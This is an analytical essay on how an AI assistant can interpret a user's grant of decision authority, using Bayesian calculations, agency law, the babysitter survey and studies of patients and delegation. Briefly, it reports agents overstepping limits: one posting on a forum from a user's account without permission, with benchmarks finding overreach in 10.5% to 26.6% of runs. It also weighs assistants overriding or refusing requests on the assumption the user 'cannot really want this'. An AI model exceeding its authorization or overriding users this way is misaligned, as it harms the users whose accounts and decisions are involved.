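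For example, suppose a bargain gives the woman 98 points now and takes away 100 at the next step. If the assistant thinks her discount factor γ is 0.98, it will calculate that the bargain is worth nothing to her. It could therefore add the bargain, at any size, to its estimate of her reward function and still predict the same behaviour. If her γ is actually 0.99, the bargain loses her 1 point, and a version 10,000 times as large loses her 10,000 points, which may outweigh everything else she cares about.

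This is a worst case. Skalse and Abate prove that such reward functions exist, but not that an assistant is likely to settle on one, and Hong and colleagues' results with players show that inference can degrade gradually in practice. A designer could also rule out reward functions with huge amounts that cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest this kind of restriction, but warn that it must not exclude the true reward function.

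## A request to take over decisions

Most of the woman's orders so far have been about outcomes. When she says "Send the one with the heron," the assistant can compare that outcome with others she might have wanted. But she specifies no outcome when she tells the assistant, "You decide about the cards from now on." She is giving it the choice, and she may not yet have a view about any particular card.

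Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. They distinguish *execution* (how much of the work the AI does), *collaboration* (how involved the person stays), *leadership* (how far the AI directs the activity) and *authority* (whether important actions need the person's approval). If the woman says "Answer all of these, but show me before you post them", she hands over the work but keeps the authority to approve it. If she says "Tell me which of these deserve an answer and I'll write to them", she hands over the decision about whom to answer and still writes the replies herself. "From now on, you deal with my correspondence" could hand over the work, the decisions or both.

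A request to take over decisions is awkward for an assistant that treats orders as evidence, because the assistant must act on its estimate of what the user wants, and the request contains nothing that would correct a mistaken estimate. An order for a particular outcome can provide that correction.

### What "you decide" can express

Suppose her cousin offers to visit on either of two weekends, and she tells the assistant, "You decide." She might be expressing any of these:

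- *Indifference.* Both weekends suit her equally. The assistant can pick either, but it shouldn't conclude that she won't care about the next visit.
- *Trust.* One weekend is better, and she thinks the assistant is more likely to know which, perhaps because it keeps her diary.
- *Fatigue.* She could choose well tomorrow, but she doesn't want to think about it tonight. If the cousin can wait a day, so can the assistant.
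- *A wish to avoid blame.* She prefers the weekend that is awkward for her cousin and would like to be able to say that she didn't pick it. The assistant then has to work out which one she prefers, because she does have a preference.
- *A lasting transfer.* From now on, the assistant arranges her visitors, and she will live with what it arranges.

Only the transfer gives the assistant any say over the visit after this one. If she dislikes the result and was merely tired, she will assume the decision was always hers and change it, whereas after a transfer she has to take the decision back first.

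An assistant could also decline and return the decision to her. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the better response to important life decisions. In its tests, a simulated user asks a language model to make such a decision, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason such as stress. The 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 39.2% on average. They typically hesitated and then recommended something anyway. The researchers want the user to remain the ultimate source of her own actions, and they assume that a brief exchange is too little to base a consequential decision on. This reasoning seems right when a stranger asks whether to quit her job, but it is weaker when an assistant has handled someone's diary for a year and the question is which weekend her cousin should come.

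### Meta-choice

When the woman could have decided for herself and told the assistant to decide instead, she made a meta-choice between two ways of directing it. Jeon and colleagues apply the Boltzmann rule to such choices. In their model, a person first picks a type of feedback, such as a correction or the off switch, and then a particular signal of that type. Write Cᵢ for the choice set of type i. The probability that she picks this type is

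P(Cᵢ | r) = exp(β₀ · r̄(Cᵢ)) / Σ exp(β₀ · r̄(Cⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all the types she could have used. Here r̄(Cᵢ) is the average reward she would get by using type i, given how well she chooses within it, and β₀ is how reliably she picks the better type. Multiplying this by the usual probability of her particular signal within the type gives the probability of everything she did.

They tested the idea on a simulated robot crossing a grid towards a goal, with lava in the way. The person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction still led through lava, so switching off was best. When she switched it off, a robot that considered the corrections she could have made became more certain that lava was bad than a robot that ignored them. In another layout, a correction was best, and the robot that considered the unused off switch learned that reaching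 the goal mattered to her. In both layouts, the robot that considered the feedback she hadn't used behaved better in new environments. Its advantage grew with β₀ and vanished at β₀ = 0, where she picks the type of feedback at random.

A real robot wouldn't know β₀, so Jeon and colleagues also gave the robot wrong values, averaging the results over 50 random reward functions. If the simulated person chose the type of feedback with at least moderate care, a wrong value hardly affected the robot's beliefs. But if she chose it at random and the robot assumed she had a reason, its beliefs went badly wrong and it behaved worse. The researchers conclude that when a person shows little sign of choosing the type of feedback for its results, it is safer not to assume that she does.

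### Handing over as evidence about the plan

The example below extends Jeon and colleagues' formula to a person who hands over her decisions. They don't apply it to this case themselves, and the numbers are invented.

The assistant has a plan for the woman's letters, based on what it believes she wants. The plan is worth 1 to her if those beliefs are right and 0 if they are wrong, and the assistant thinks the two equally likely. Deciding about the letters herself is worth 0.8. With β₀ = 2,

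- P(she hands over | the beliefs are right) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 × (0.8 − 1))) ≈ 0.60
- P(she hands over | the beliefs are wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.17

and her request raises the assistant's confidence in its beliefs from 0.50 to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.17) ≈ 0.78.

The calculation is correct only if she knows the plan. If she has never seen it, she can go only by how good she expects it to be, so she is equally likely to hand over the decision whether the plan is good or bad. Her request is then no evidence about the plan, and the assistant's confidence should stay at 0.50. An assistant that raises it to 0.78 has wrongly treated her trust as evidence that she checked the plan. With β₀ = 5, the same mistake would raise it to 0.98.

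One mistake of this size would do little harm here, because a plan with a 78% chance of being worth 1 is still slightly worse than letting her decide. But if she repeats the request a week later, still without having seen a draft, and the assistant updates in the same way, its confidence reaches 93%. It then expects to run her correspondence better than she would.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies trust of this kind in a formal model. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab would be worth 430 if the shelf bracket were sound, but the robot's sensors show that the bracket is about to give way, which makes the grab worth −840. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will fail, so she expects a gain of 49 and lets the robot go ahead. She would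 have done the same if the bracket had been sound, so her consent gives no information about the bracket's condition.

Wheeler and colleagues' participants were in a similar position. Those who trusted the AI agent more wanted it to do more, and each extra point of trust was associated with about half a point more automation on a five-point scale. But they were rating imaginary scenarios and had no agent's work to look at, so the quality of any particular plan can't have influenced their answers.

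Fatigue weakens the evidence even when she knows the plan. Jeon and colleagues mention that a person may weigh the reward against her effort. If she is so tired that deciding is worth only 0.3 to her tonight, she is likely to hand over a bad plan as well as a good one, and the assistant's confidence should rise only to 0.69.

An assistant should therefore show her its plan first if it wants to treat her request as evidence about that plan. If it drafts a week of replies and she reads them before saying "Fine, you decide", the figure of 0.78 is justified.

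### Choosing a reading

The assistant also has to work out how much she handed over. Suppose that before she spoke, it gave a probability of 0.8 to the narrow possibility, that she wanted only her routine letters answered, and 0.2 to the broad one, that she wanted everything decided for her. She would use sweeping words like "deal with my correspondence" with probability 0.3 in the narrow case and 0.9 in the broad one. After she has used them, the probability of the broad one is

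(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

Say she loses 10 if the assistant takes over everything when she meant little, and 2 if it takes over little when she meant everything. Asking costs her 1 and, for now, always gets a correct answer. The expected losses are then

- acting on the narrow reading: 0.43 × 2 ≈ 0.86
- asking: 1
- acting on the literal reading: 0.57 × 10 ≈ 5.7

so the assistant should answer the routine letters and leave the rest. The literal reading beats the narrow one only when the probability that she meant everything exceeds 10/12, or about 0.83. Even then, asking does better than both. It is the best of the three whenever that probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the literal reading is best only above 0.9.

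These results depend on the losses. In the table, the probability that she meant everything stays at 0.43.

| Situation | Loss if it takes too much | Loss if it takes too little | Narrow reading | Asking | Literal reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 10 | 2 | **0.86** | 1 | 5.7 |
| Friends are waiting for replies | 10 | 4 | 1.7 | **1** | 5.7 |
| She is at breakfast and easy to ask | 10 | 2 | 0.86 | **0.5** | 5.7 |
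| She can undo anything the assistant does | 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 1 | **0.57** |
| She is in hospital and bills are due | 10 | 20 | 8.6 | 8 | **5.7** |

The literal reading is the best choice in the last two rows, for different reasons. In one, taking over too many decisions does little damage. In the other, it does as much damage as before, but leaving the bills unpaid would be worse, and she is in no state to answer questions.

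*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives an example of how much the stakes can matter even when the wording of an instruction stays the same. A user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in her Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where she can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to follow this instruction, but deleting it permanently may not be. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that tried to recognize a user's intentions and, like DWIM, had to decide when to act and when to ask.

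### The case for taking her at her word

A calculation about losses may seem to miss the point, because the letters belong to her. The argument for the literal reading runs as follows:

1. The letters are hers, so she has the right to decide what happens to them.
2. This right includes letting someone else decide.
3. Her words hand over all of her correspondence.
4. An assistant that takes on less puts its own judgement in place of hers.
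5. It should therefore take on everything.

Her friends might dispute the first premise. Someone who writes to her about a divorce expects her to read the letter, and has some claim on how she treats it. But this seems a reason for her to hesitate before handing over such letters, and it gives the assistant no right to decide for her.

The second premise is true of most letters, but some acts lose their point when someone else performs them. A condolence letter is meant to express her own sorrow, which nobody else can feel for her. An assistant could therefore write every letter and still not provide what she would have given by writing herself.

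Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A defender of the narrow reading can agree that she has the right to hand over her correspondence but deny that she has done so. Because she has that right, the assistant must follow her decision, but the right doesn't show what she decided.

A good objection is that if the assistant discounts sweeping words because people use them loosely, she may have no way to say that she wants to hand everything over, since even "absolutely everything" is sweeping. The calculation can meet this objection only if some sentence can convince the assistant that she means it. Suppose she says, "Answer all of it, including my friends, and don't show me first," and that she would say this with probability 0.6 when she means everything and 0.01 when she doesn't. The probability that she means everything then rises from 0.2 to 0.94, and the literal reading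 is best even with the original losses, so an assistant that discounted this sentence too would be overruling her.

On the fourth premise, the assistant can start by taking over fewer decisions and tell her so, which leaves her free to insist on more. If it starts with too many, it may have written to a friend before she can object. But starting with fewer respects her only if insisting once is enough. If she has to repeat herself for every batch of letters, the assistant is wearing her down, and the premise is correct.

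### The case for taking over less

The argument for the narrower reading begins with the claim that people use broad words loosely. Some evidence supports this claim. When Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of a communication task an AI should do, only 25.3% of answers were "the entire amount". But the assistant has already allowed for loose talk, since the 0.3 in the calculation is the chance that she would say "deal with my correspondence" and mean little. If it then uses loose talk as a reason to do less than the calculation supports, it counts that reason twice.

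The next claim is that taking over too many decisions is harder to undo than taking over too few. This is plainly true when sending a letter ends a friendship. But waiting can also do lasting damage if the unanswered letter is a tax demand or an invitation to a dying friend's birthday.

The narrow reading is worst when the assistant doesn't tell her about it. She believes the assistant is dealing with all her letters, so she stops looking at them, and her friends' letters pile up unread. If that raises the loss from taking too little from 2 to 8, the average loss from the narrow reading is 3.4, and the assistant should have asked. It can avoid this by saying, "I'll answer the routine ones and leave your friends' letters on the desk. Tell me if you want me to do those too." Even if she doesn't reply, she knows which letters it is leaving to her.

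The last premise is that she corrects the assistant less once she has handed over the decisions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) stresses how much delegation between people relies on correction. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and can correct him in conversation when his understanding of the job drifts. Suppose the woman used to have a 0.5 probability each week of noticing and correcting a bad habit of the assistant's, so that the habit lasted two weeks on average. If that probability falls to 0.05, the habit will last twenty weeks on average.

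Her silence can also mislead the assistant. Suppose it starts with even odds that its way of writing to her friends is right, then hears no complaint for four weeks. If she were still reading the letters and had a 50% chance each week of objecting to a bad style, the four quiet weeks would raise its confidence to 0.94. If she has stopped reading them and has only a 5% chance each week of objecting, its confidence should rise only to 0.55. An assistant that forgets why she is quiet will become too confident after losing its main source of correction.

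One objection is that she told the assistant to take over because she wanted to correct it less. That is a fair objection to an assistant that keeps sending her drafts to read, but it doesn't justify treating her silence as approval. The assistant can also learn from other people, for instance when an old friend writes back to ask whether something is wrong.

### "She cannot really want this"

An assistant can justify either the narrow reading or a refusal by assuming that she can't really want what she asked for. Sometimes this is correct, as when she didn't want to pay the plumber four thousand pounds. But an assistant that is free to assume this whenever it likes can ignore any request.

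An assistant can avoid taking a user's request to make her decisions too literally by starting with a low prior probability that she wants everything decided for her. If that probability is 0.001, and each request is three times as likely if she does want this, she has to ask seven times before the literal reading becomes more probable than the narrow one. This assumes the assistant treats each request as independent evidence. If the prior is zero, no number of requests will change the assistant's reading.

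The assistant can also explain her words away. In the calculation above, she would use sweeping words with probability 0.9 if she meant everything and 0.3 if she didn't. If the assistant decides that she is exhausted, and that exhausted people say such things whatever they want, it can raise the 0.3 to 0.9. Her words then don't change the probability that she means everything, which stays at 0.2. If she insists, the assistant can put that down to exhaustion as well. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that, for any set of wants, some theory of a person's mistakes will make her behaviour consistent with them.

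The thought that she can't really want what she asks for can also lead an assistant to do more than she asked. It could decide that she wouldn't really want to be bothered with something, and handle it for her. If she says months later that she wants to answer her own letters again, the assistant could use the same reasoning to keep answering them.

The assistant should doubt her request only if it can name, before she replies, something she could say that would convince it. If there is nothing, it has stopped treating her words as evidence. The doubt should also rest on something specific to her or the occasion. The assistant has a reason to wait until morning if she got home from a funeral an hour ago, or if she said the opposite last week. A general opinion that people should write their own letters is not a reason, because it would apply equally to someone who had thought the matter over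 for a year.

The alternative must also be something she could have meant. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a similar test for a program that monitors an agent on a mobile phone. The program may step in from the first action that no legitimate reading of the user's request explains. By "deal with my correspondence", the woman could have meant that her assistant should answer only the routine letters, but not that it should write to her friends suggesting they telephone instead. The test also limits how much more an assistant may do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes an agent whose user let it consult a forum about a programming error, which didn't include posting there from the user's account, as the agent did. Agents in that paper's benchmark went beyond their instructions in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs.

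Finally, when the assistant doubts an instruction, it should only ask a question or do less for the moment, and it should comply once she has heard the doubt and repeated the instruction. This shouldn't apply when she tells the assistant to stop or to hand something back. If obeying such an order turns out to be a mistake, she can hand the letters over again, but if disobeying is the mistake, she may be unable to get them back.

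### Asking someone who wants to be left alone

Asking her what she meant is often an easy solution when the transfer is lasting. In the original calculation, a perfect answer would be worth at most 0.86, the loss she could expect under the narrow reading, so asking isn't worthwhile if the question itself causes a loss of 1. But she said "from now on". If the loss under the narrow reading recurs every month and she never corrects the assistant, she would lose about 10 over a year, while she has to answer the question only once.

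Asking her a question hands back a small part of the burden she was trying to get rid of, and the people who mind this most are likely to be those who meant the request most fully. Suppose the loss from having to answer is 0.5 if she wanted a little help and 3 if she wanted to hear no more about her letters. With a 43% chance that she meant everything, the expected loss from asking is about 1.6, nearly twice that from acting on the narrow reading. Sturgeon and colleagues generally favour clarifying questions, but they accept that some experienced users know a request is ambiguous and would still rather have the assistant's best guess than a delay.

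Her answer may also be poor evidence. If she was too tired to think about her letters, she is too tired to think about how many of them to hand over, and she may say "Yes, yes, all of it" just to end the conversation. Suppose she always gives that answer when she means everything, and gives it a quarter of the time when she doesn't. Hearing it raises the probability that she means everything from 0.43 to 0.75. This is still below 0.83, so the assistant has taken up her time and should still answer only the routine letters, as it would have done without asking. Her "yes" would change the assistant's decision only if she gave it less than about 15% of the time when she didn't mean everything.

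Even a careful answer can reflect only trust. In Tong's warehouse, the robot can check with the operator before it grabs the item, for a penalty of 100. If the operator relies on what she already believes, she will tell it to go ahead, so the robot gains nothing by asking. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, she will infer the hazard and stop it, and on average the two do better by 96 than if it never asked. Similarly, if the assistant asks a woman who trusts it, "Shall I answer Helen's letter?", she will say yes. If it asks instead, "Helen's husband has died. Shall I answer, or will you?", she has the fact she needs to decide sensibly.

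Pochampally separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact, a difference that matters a good deal after a request to take over. "Does this include your friends?" is a question about what she meant, and she has to answer it only once. "May I send this?" is a request for permission, and an assistant that repeats it for each letter gives back the decisions she tried to hand over. Pochampally also found that a plain "yes" settled a model's simple permission question 97.5% of the time, but settled mixed questions far less reliably. The assistant should therefore ask about one thing, choose the letters on which the two readings differ most, and wait until she is already looking at her post. Until then it can act on the narrow reading.

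### Taking over part of it, for a while

The assistant could also answer the routine letters and draft replies to her friends for her to post. Suppose this option has a loss of 0.5 if she wanted only a little help, because she has to look through drafts she didn't ask for, and a loss of 1 if she wanted everything done. Its expected loss is then 0.71, which is lower than that of the narrow reading, asking or the literal reading under the original losses.

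Some of Wheeler and colleagues' participants described arrangements like this. One wanted the AI to adjust the treatment of a medical condition "autonomously", but wanted to "approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find appointment times but get approval before confirming any. Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept a right of review, approval or veto. Either few people want such a right, or few think to mention it. If few think to mention it, an assistant can't treat the omission as consent.

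Partial acceptance can also vary with the kind of letter. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives each class of task a number between 0 and 1, the share that the system may handle, and caps it according to how much evidence supports trusting the system with that class. For the woman's post, the number might be 1 for invoices, 0.8 for appointments, and 0 for letters from friends until she has read some of the drafts. The cap depends on the assistant's record, so her saying "you decide" would let the assistant go up to the cap but wouldn't raise it.

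With *revocable* acceptance, the assistant takes on everything and she can take any of it back. People usually hand things over to each other this way, and it is appealing because it follows her words and still protects her if she didn't mean them. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes describing a hand-over by its scope, how the person checks it afterwards, and how she recovers control when something goes wrong. It points out that a broad hand-over with timely recovery may involve better oversight than a narrow one that nobody inspects.

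But revoking the hand-over prevents only the harm that hasn't happened yet. With a 43% chance that she meant everything, taking on everything with the option to revoke is better than the narrow reading only if that option cuts the loss from overreaching from 10 to below 1.5. It probably does for invoices, but with friends, the first cold letter may do most of the damage. She also has to notice that something is wrong, and she handed over her letters so that she wouldn't have to look at them.

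Taking control back has its own drawbacks. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models a manager who can switch between working on a project with an AI system's help and leaving it to run alone. The manager pays a fee for each switch, which discourages going back and forth. For the woman, the equivalent of the fee would be the reading she has to do. Her tastes and her skill at writing letters haven't changed, but if she takes her correspondence back in October, she has to read what the assistant has been telling her friends since spring.

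The assistant can reduce this drawback by keeping a short record of what it promised to whom. It can also take over answering her friends' letters for only a month at a time, after which she answers them herself unless she renews the arrangement. She may forget to renew it and let letters pile up because she thinks somebody is answering them, so the assistant has to tell her the end date when it accepts.

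## How people give and understand grants of authority

The calculation about "deal with my correspondence" used invented figures for how often a woman would say this when she wanted a little help and when she wanted everything decided for her. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but courts have long had to decide how much authority a person's words give someone else, and researchers have studied how readily patients and experimental subjects hand over decisions.

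### What an agent may reasonably believe

American lawyers often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't a statute, but courts frequently follow it. Under *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* to do something if, when he does it, he reasonably believes that the principal wishes him to, and his belief accords with what the principal has expressed to him.

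This legal rule is closer to the evidential reading than one might expect, since it makes authority depend on a belief about someone's wishes. It has two limits that a pure estimate of reward lacks. A secretary who correctly guesses a wish that her employer has never expressed has no authority to act on it. And because the belief must be reasonable at the time of acting, an instruction from March doesn't authorize a letter in June if the secretary learned in May that her employer's wishes had changed.

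Another section of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, explains how the agent should choose between meanings. If he knows what the principal means by her words, he follows that meaning, even if nobody else would understand them that way. Otherwise he reads them as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty to act in her interests. So if the woman always says "deal with" when she means "sort", a secretary who knows this has authority only to sort. A new secretary has to rely on ordinary usage and what is on the desk.

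An agent's authority extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. In Open Casebook's example, someone driving a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a gaming system. An auctioneer may accept bids without separate permission, because that is how auctioneers sell things.

An agent's incidental acts can bind the principal to terms the principal didn't notice. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case about homeowners whose roofers ordered and opened packs of shingles with contract terms printed on them. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners. The roofers could hardly have laid the shingles without opening the packs. An Open Casebook problem describes a photographer's business manager who deposits a cheque with a line on the back saying that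 endorsement releases all claims. The manager understands from the photographer that she may deposit cheques but not make other agreements for him, so she seems to have no actual authority to release the claims.

### General words in formal documents

Courts are stricter about *powers of attorney*, the documents that authorize one person to act for another in legal and financial matters. Under *Gouldy v. Metcalf*, a Texas case, context restricts the meaning of general words, and the document confers no power that its terms don't warrant. The court admitted that the general grant in that case was very comprehensive, but still limited it to the acts that the more specific grants authorized.

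An Arkansas opinion in case.law's collection applies the same approach to a document that authorized a man to collect rent, sell crops and timber, pay taxes, defend the title to some land, and do anything else that seemed best to him. The court read that last power as covering whatever he needed to do for the listed tasks, and nothing unconnected with them. Montana Code Annotated's *Interpretation of authority given partly in general and partly in specific terms* (2025) sets out a similar rule, which Montana has had by statute since 1895. When a grant is partly general and partly specific, the general part gives no higher powers than the specific part.

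Even a very general power is limited to its subject. In *Von Wedel v. McGrath* (OpenJurist), a document authorized an agent to handle a man's usual business affairs, and the court found nothing in it to suggest that the agent could give away the man's property. The reason for a grant can also limit it. *Secretarial practice*, a manual for company secretaries, cites the 1885 English case *Danby v. Coutts*, in which the document opened with a statement that the principal was going abroad and wanted someone to act in his absence. The court held that the powers lasted only while he was away.

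These decisions are weaker evidence about what people mean than they may appear. A principal can usually sign another document if the first gives her attorney too little power, but she may lose her house if it gives too much. Judges may read such documents strictly to prevent the worse mistake, whatever most principals intended. The lawyers who draft them also know that courts read them strictly and list the powers their clients want, so an omitted power is stronger evidence of what the client meant than a phrase omitted from a casual remark to an assistant.

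The rules give mixed results when applied to the letters. If the woman had said "Sort the post, pay the invoices and do whatever else seems best", the Montana rule would limit the assistant to similar chores. "Deal with my correspondence" contains no list, so that rule doesn't narrow it. The limit in *Von Wedel* would keep the assistant away from her savings, but not from letters to her friends, which are plainly correspondence. *Danby* would matter most if she had given a reason. If she had said "I'm in hospital, so deal with my letters", the assistant should hand them back when she comes home.

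### The babysitter and the credit card

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a broad grant of authority extended. Congress had allowed the Secretary of Education to "waive or modify" student loan rules in a national emergency. After the pandemic, the Secretary planned to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most low- and middle-income borrowers, but the Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so.

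Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, and wrote separately to defend the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept that an agency may make a decision of vast importance. Critics thought judges were using it to override the text of statutes. Barrett replied that it only describes how people normally understand instructions. In one of her examples, reported by KRDO, a grocer who usually keeps 200 apples tells a clerk to go to the orchard and buy more. The clerk has no authority to buy 1,000, because the grocer would have spoken more directly if she had wanted that many.

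In her other, better-known example, a parent hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the trip went beyond the instruction, but said context could change this, for instance if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter. She also treated an agency's history as a clue. If officials went decades without claiming a power they would have been keen to use, Congress may never have given it to them.

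Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the statute should be read as written. In her view, Congress gave the Secretary broad discretion because it couldn't foresee every emergency, and a court that demanded more specific wording would defeat the purpose of that discretion.

Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, tested the babysitter example on ordinary people, whose common sense it was supposed to reflect. They recruited 500 Americans online and analysed the answers of 475. Each participant read the instruction and one of five accounts of what the babysitter did, then said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction. A second survey, with 445 participants after exclusions, repeated the questions and added some that critics had requested.

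| What the babysitter did | Violated the instruction, first survey | Violated it, second survey | Reasonableness from 1 to 7, first survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought the children pizza and ice cream and rented a film for them | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with them and never used the credit card | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took them to the amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |
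| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 89% | 81% | 3.32 |

Hardly anyone thought that the trip violated the instruction, although participants considered it much less reasonable than the pizza. Far more objected to a babysitter who never used the card. So doing less than the words say isn't automatically the safe choice for an assistant, since the speaker may consider it disobedience.

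The survey's wording probably explains part of this. The parent said "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend", which orders the babysitter to use the card, whereas Barrett's parent only handed it over. That order makes leaving the card in a drawer look more like a violation and spending money look less like one.

Law professor Josh Blackman raised another objection in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?*, appealing to what parents would think of the trip. But in the second survey, only 7% of parents and 10% of people who had hired a babysitter said the trip violated the instruction. Tobia and colleagues also argued that textualists should care how the babysitter understands the words, because textualists read laws from the reader's side. An assistant has more reason than a court to consider the parent's view, because its task is to learn what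 this speaker wanted.

Another critic, the legal scholar Ilan Wurman, thought the result came from the question's wording, because asking whether the babysitter "violated" an instruction makes people think of its literal meaning. When people were asked instead whether the instruction authorized the trip, 85% said it did, but only 57% thought an ordinary person would understand it to allow the trip. Ilya Somin, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy, has defended Barrett's view that people expect clearer words for broad delegations than for narrow ones. The 57% result counts less strongly against that view than the 85% does, but it is still a majority.

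None of these questions is about what the parent probably wanted. Suppose one parent in ten would be happy with an overnight trip. Those parents would use these words with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.5. Then a parent who uses the words has only about a 17% chance of welcoming the trip, even if everyone agrees that the trip follows the instruction. Barrett could therefore be right that a sensible babysitter stays at home but wrong that the words forbid going.

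Her argument about the grocer also supports the opposite conclusion. The grocer would have said so if she had wanted 1,000 apples, but a parent who wanted nothing bigger than pizza could have said "nothing too expensive". This is the symmetry problem from pragmatics, which neither example solves.

Tobia and colleagues ran a separate experiment on whether people find words less clear when more depends on them. Participants read about a man who needs to know whether his bank will be open on Saturday, with either little or a lot at stake. The share who said he knew it would be open fell from 95% when the stakes were low to 86% when they were high, but the stakes had no effect on whether participants found the bank's notice clear. An assistant can likewise judge what an instruction means separately from how much is at stake. It should be more careful with a letter that could end a friendship,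 but its estimate of the losses already accounts for that. It would count the stakes twice if it also decided that "correspondence" probably excludes the letter because the letter is important.

### Patients who want the doctor to decide

Medicine has better evidence about who wants to hand over decisions. *Decision Making During Serious Illness* (Degner and Sloan, 1992) surveyed 436 people with newly diagnosed cancer and 482 members of the public about who should choose their treatment. Among the patients, 59% wanted the doctor to choose. Among the public, 64% thought they would want to choose for themselves if they had cancer. Because the groups were different people, the comparison doesn't prove that illness changes minds. But it suggests that healthy people may predict poorly what they would want when ill, and that the rules people would set for an assistant when life is calm may not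 suit them during a bad week.

Most people who leave the decision to a doctor still want a part in it. In *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (2005), Levinson and colleagues reported a survey of 2,765 American adults. Of these, 52% preferred to leave final decisions to their doctor, but 96% wanted the doctor to offer them choices and ask for their opinion, so many must have wanted both. If the woman is like them, "you decide" could mean that she wants to hear the options and then have someone else choose, which differs from both the narrow and the literal reading.

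How much people want to be involved can also change over time. *The Dynamics of Change* (Butow et al., 1997) found this in cancer patients followed from one consultation to the next, and those whose condition had recently worsened tended to want less involvement. An assistant likewise shouldn't assume that what the woman requests in her worst week is what she wants for the whole year.

Patients also ask "What would you do?", which can be a literal question about the doctor's own choice or a request for advice. Ubel and colleagues (2011) gave American doctors a choice between two treatments for colon cancer, one with a higher death rate and the other with more unpleasant complications. When the doctors imagined having the cancer themselves, 38% chose the treatment with the higher death rate, but only 25% recommended it when advising a patient. A doctor's answer may therefore depend on how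 they interpret the question. An assistant has a similar choice when the woman asks which invitation it would accept. She presumably wants to know which would suit her, and an answer based on anything else would mislead her.

### What people give up to keep a decision

Patients who let the doctor decide may simply think that the doctor knows more. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to remove explanations of this kind. A participant could choose a project and how much effort to invest in it, or let another person do both. The experiment had two stages:

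1. In ten such games, the participant stated the least effort that the other person would have to make before she would hand over the decision. At that point, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive to her.
2. Later, she saw the chances and payoffs from both options as plain lotteries, with nobody deciding anything, and stated what each lottery was worth to her.

On average, participants valued the lottery they got from handing over the decision about 17% more than the one they got from keeping it. The two would have been worth the same to them if they had cared only about money. They had refused to give up the decision until doing so paid noticeably better, and most of them did this to some degree.

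This result lowers the prior probability that someone wants to hand over everything, because she would have to expect a real improvement before agreeing. It barely changes what the assistant can infer about its plan from a request. If the woman's taste for deciding makes keeping her letters worth 17% more to her, her request raises the assistant's confidence in a plan she has seen to 0.80 instead of the earlier 0.78.

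Most of the cancer patients were willing to let someone else decide, which seems to contradict the experiment, but their situation was different. The participants in the laboratory had no expert to turn to, and a wrong choice lost them a little money. A patient who chooses badly may have to live with having made that choice. The woman writing to her friends is somewhere between the two, because she knows more about her friends than anyone else does but may also feel guilty about what she writes or fails to write.

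### Vague on purpose

Bartling and colleagues' participants had to state exactly what they wanted in return for a decision. Outside the laboratory, people can leave this unsaid, and sometimes they benefit from doing so. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025, *Nature*) used a task in which people report the result of a die roll and earn more for higher numbers. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Depending on the group, those who delegated wrote explicit rules, chose examples for the machine to learn from, or set a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

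About 95% of the people who reported their own die rolls were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules for a machine to follow and only 12% to 16% of those who set it a goal. Participants who wrote rules had to tell the machine to report a false number, such as a six when the die showed a two, while those who set a goal could cheat just by moving a dial towards profit.

The goal was vague about the method, but participants could easily have worked out that a machine can't earn more from a fixed die roll without misreporting it. The experiment therefore shows that people ask for dishonest results more readily when they don't have to spell them out, but not that they don't know what they are asking for.

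An assistant that treats words as evidence can learn more from some vague instructions than they appear to convey. Suppose a woman says of her former landlord, "Do whatever it takes to get my deposit back." The assistant might correctly infer that she would be pleased if it told him a useful lie, and that she would rather not have to ask for one. That inference doesn't give her the right to have the landlord deceived. She also might not defend the lie if he found out, because she may have left it unsaid so that she could disown it. The assistant should leave the lie out unless she explicitly asks for it.

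### From babysitters to AI assistants

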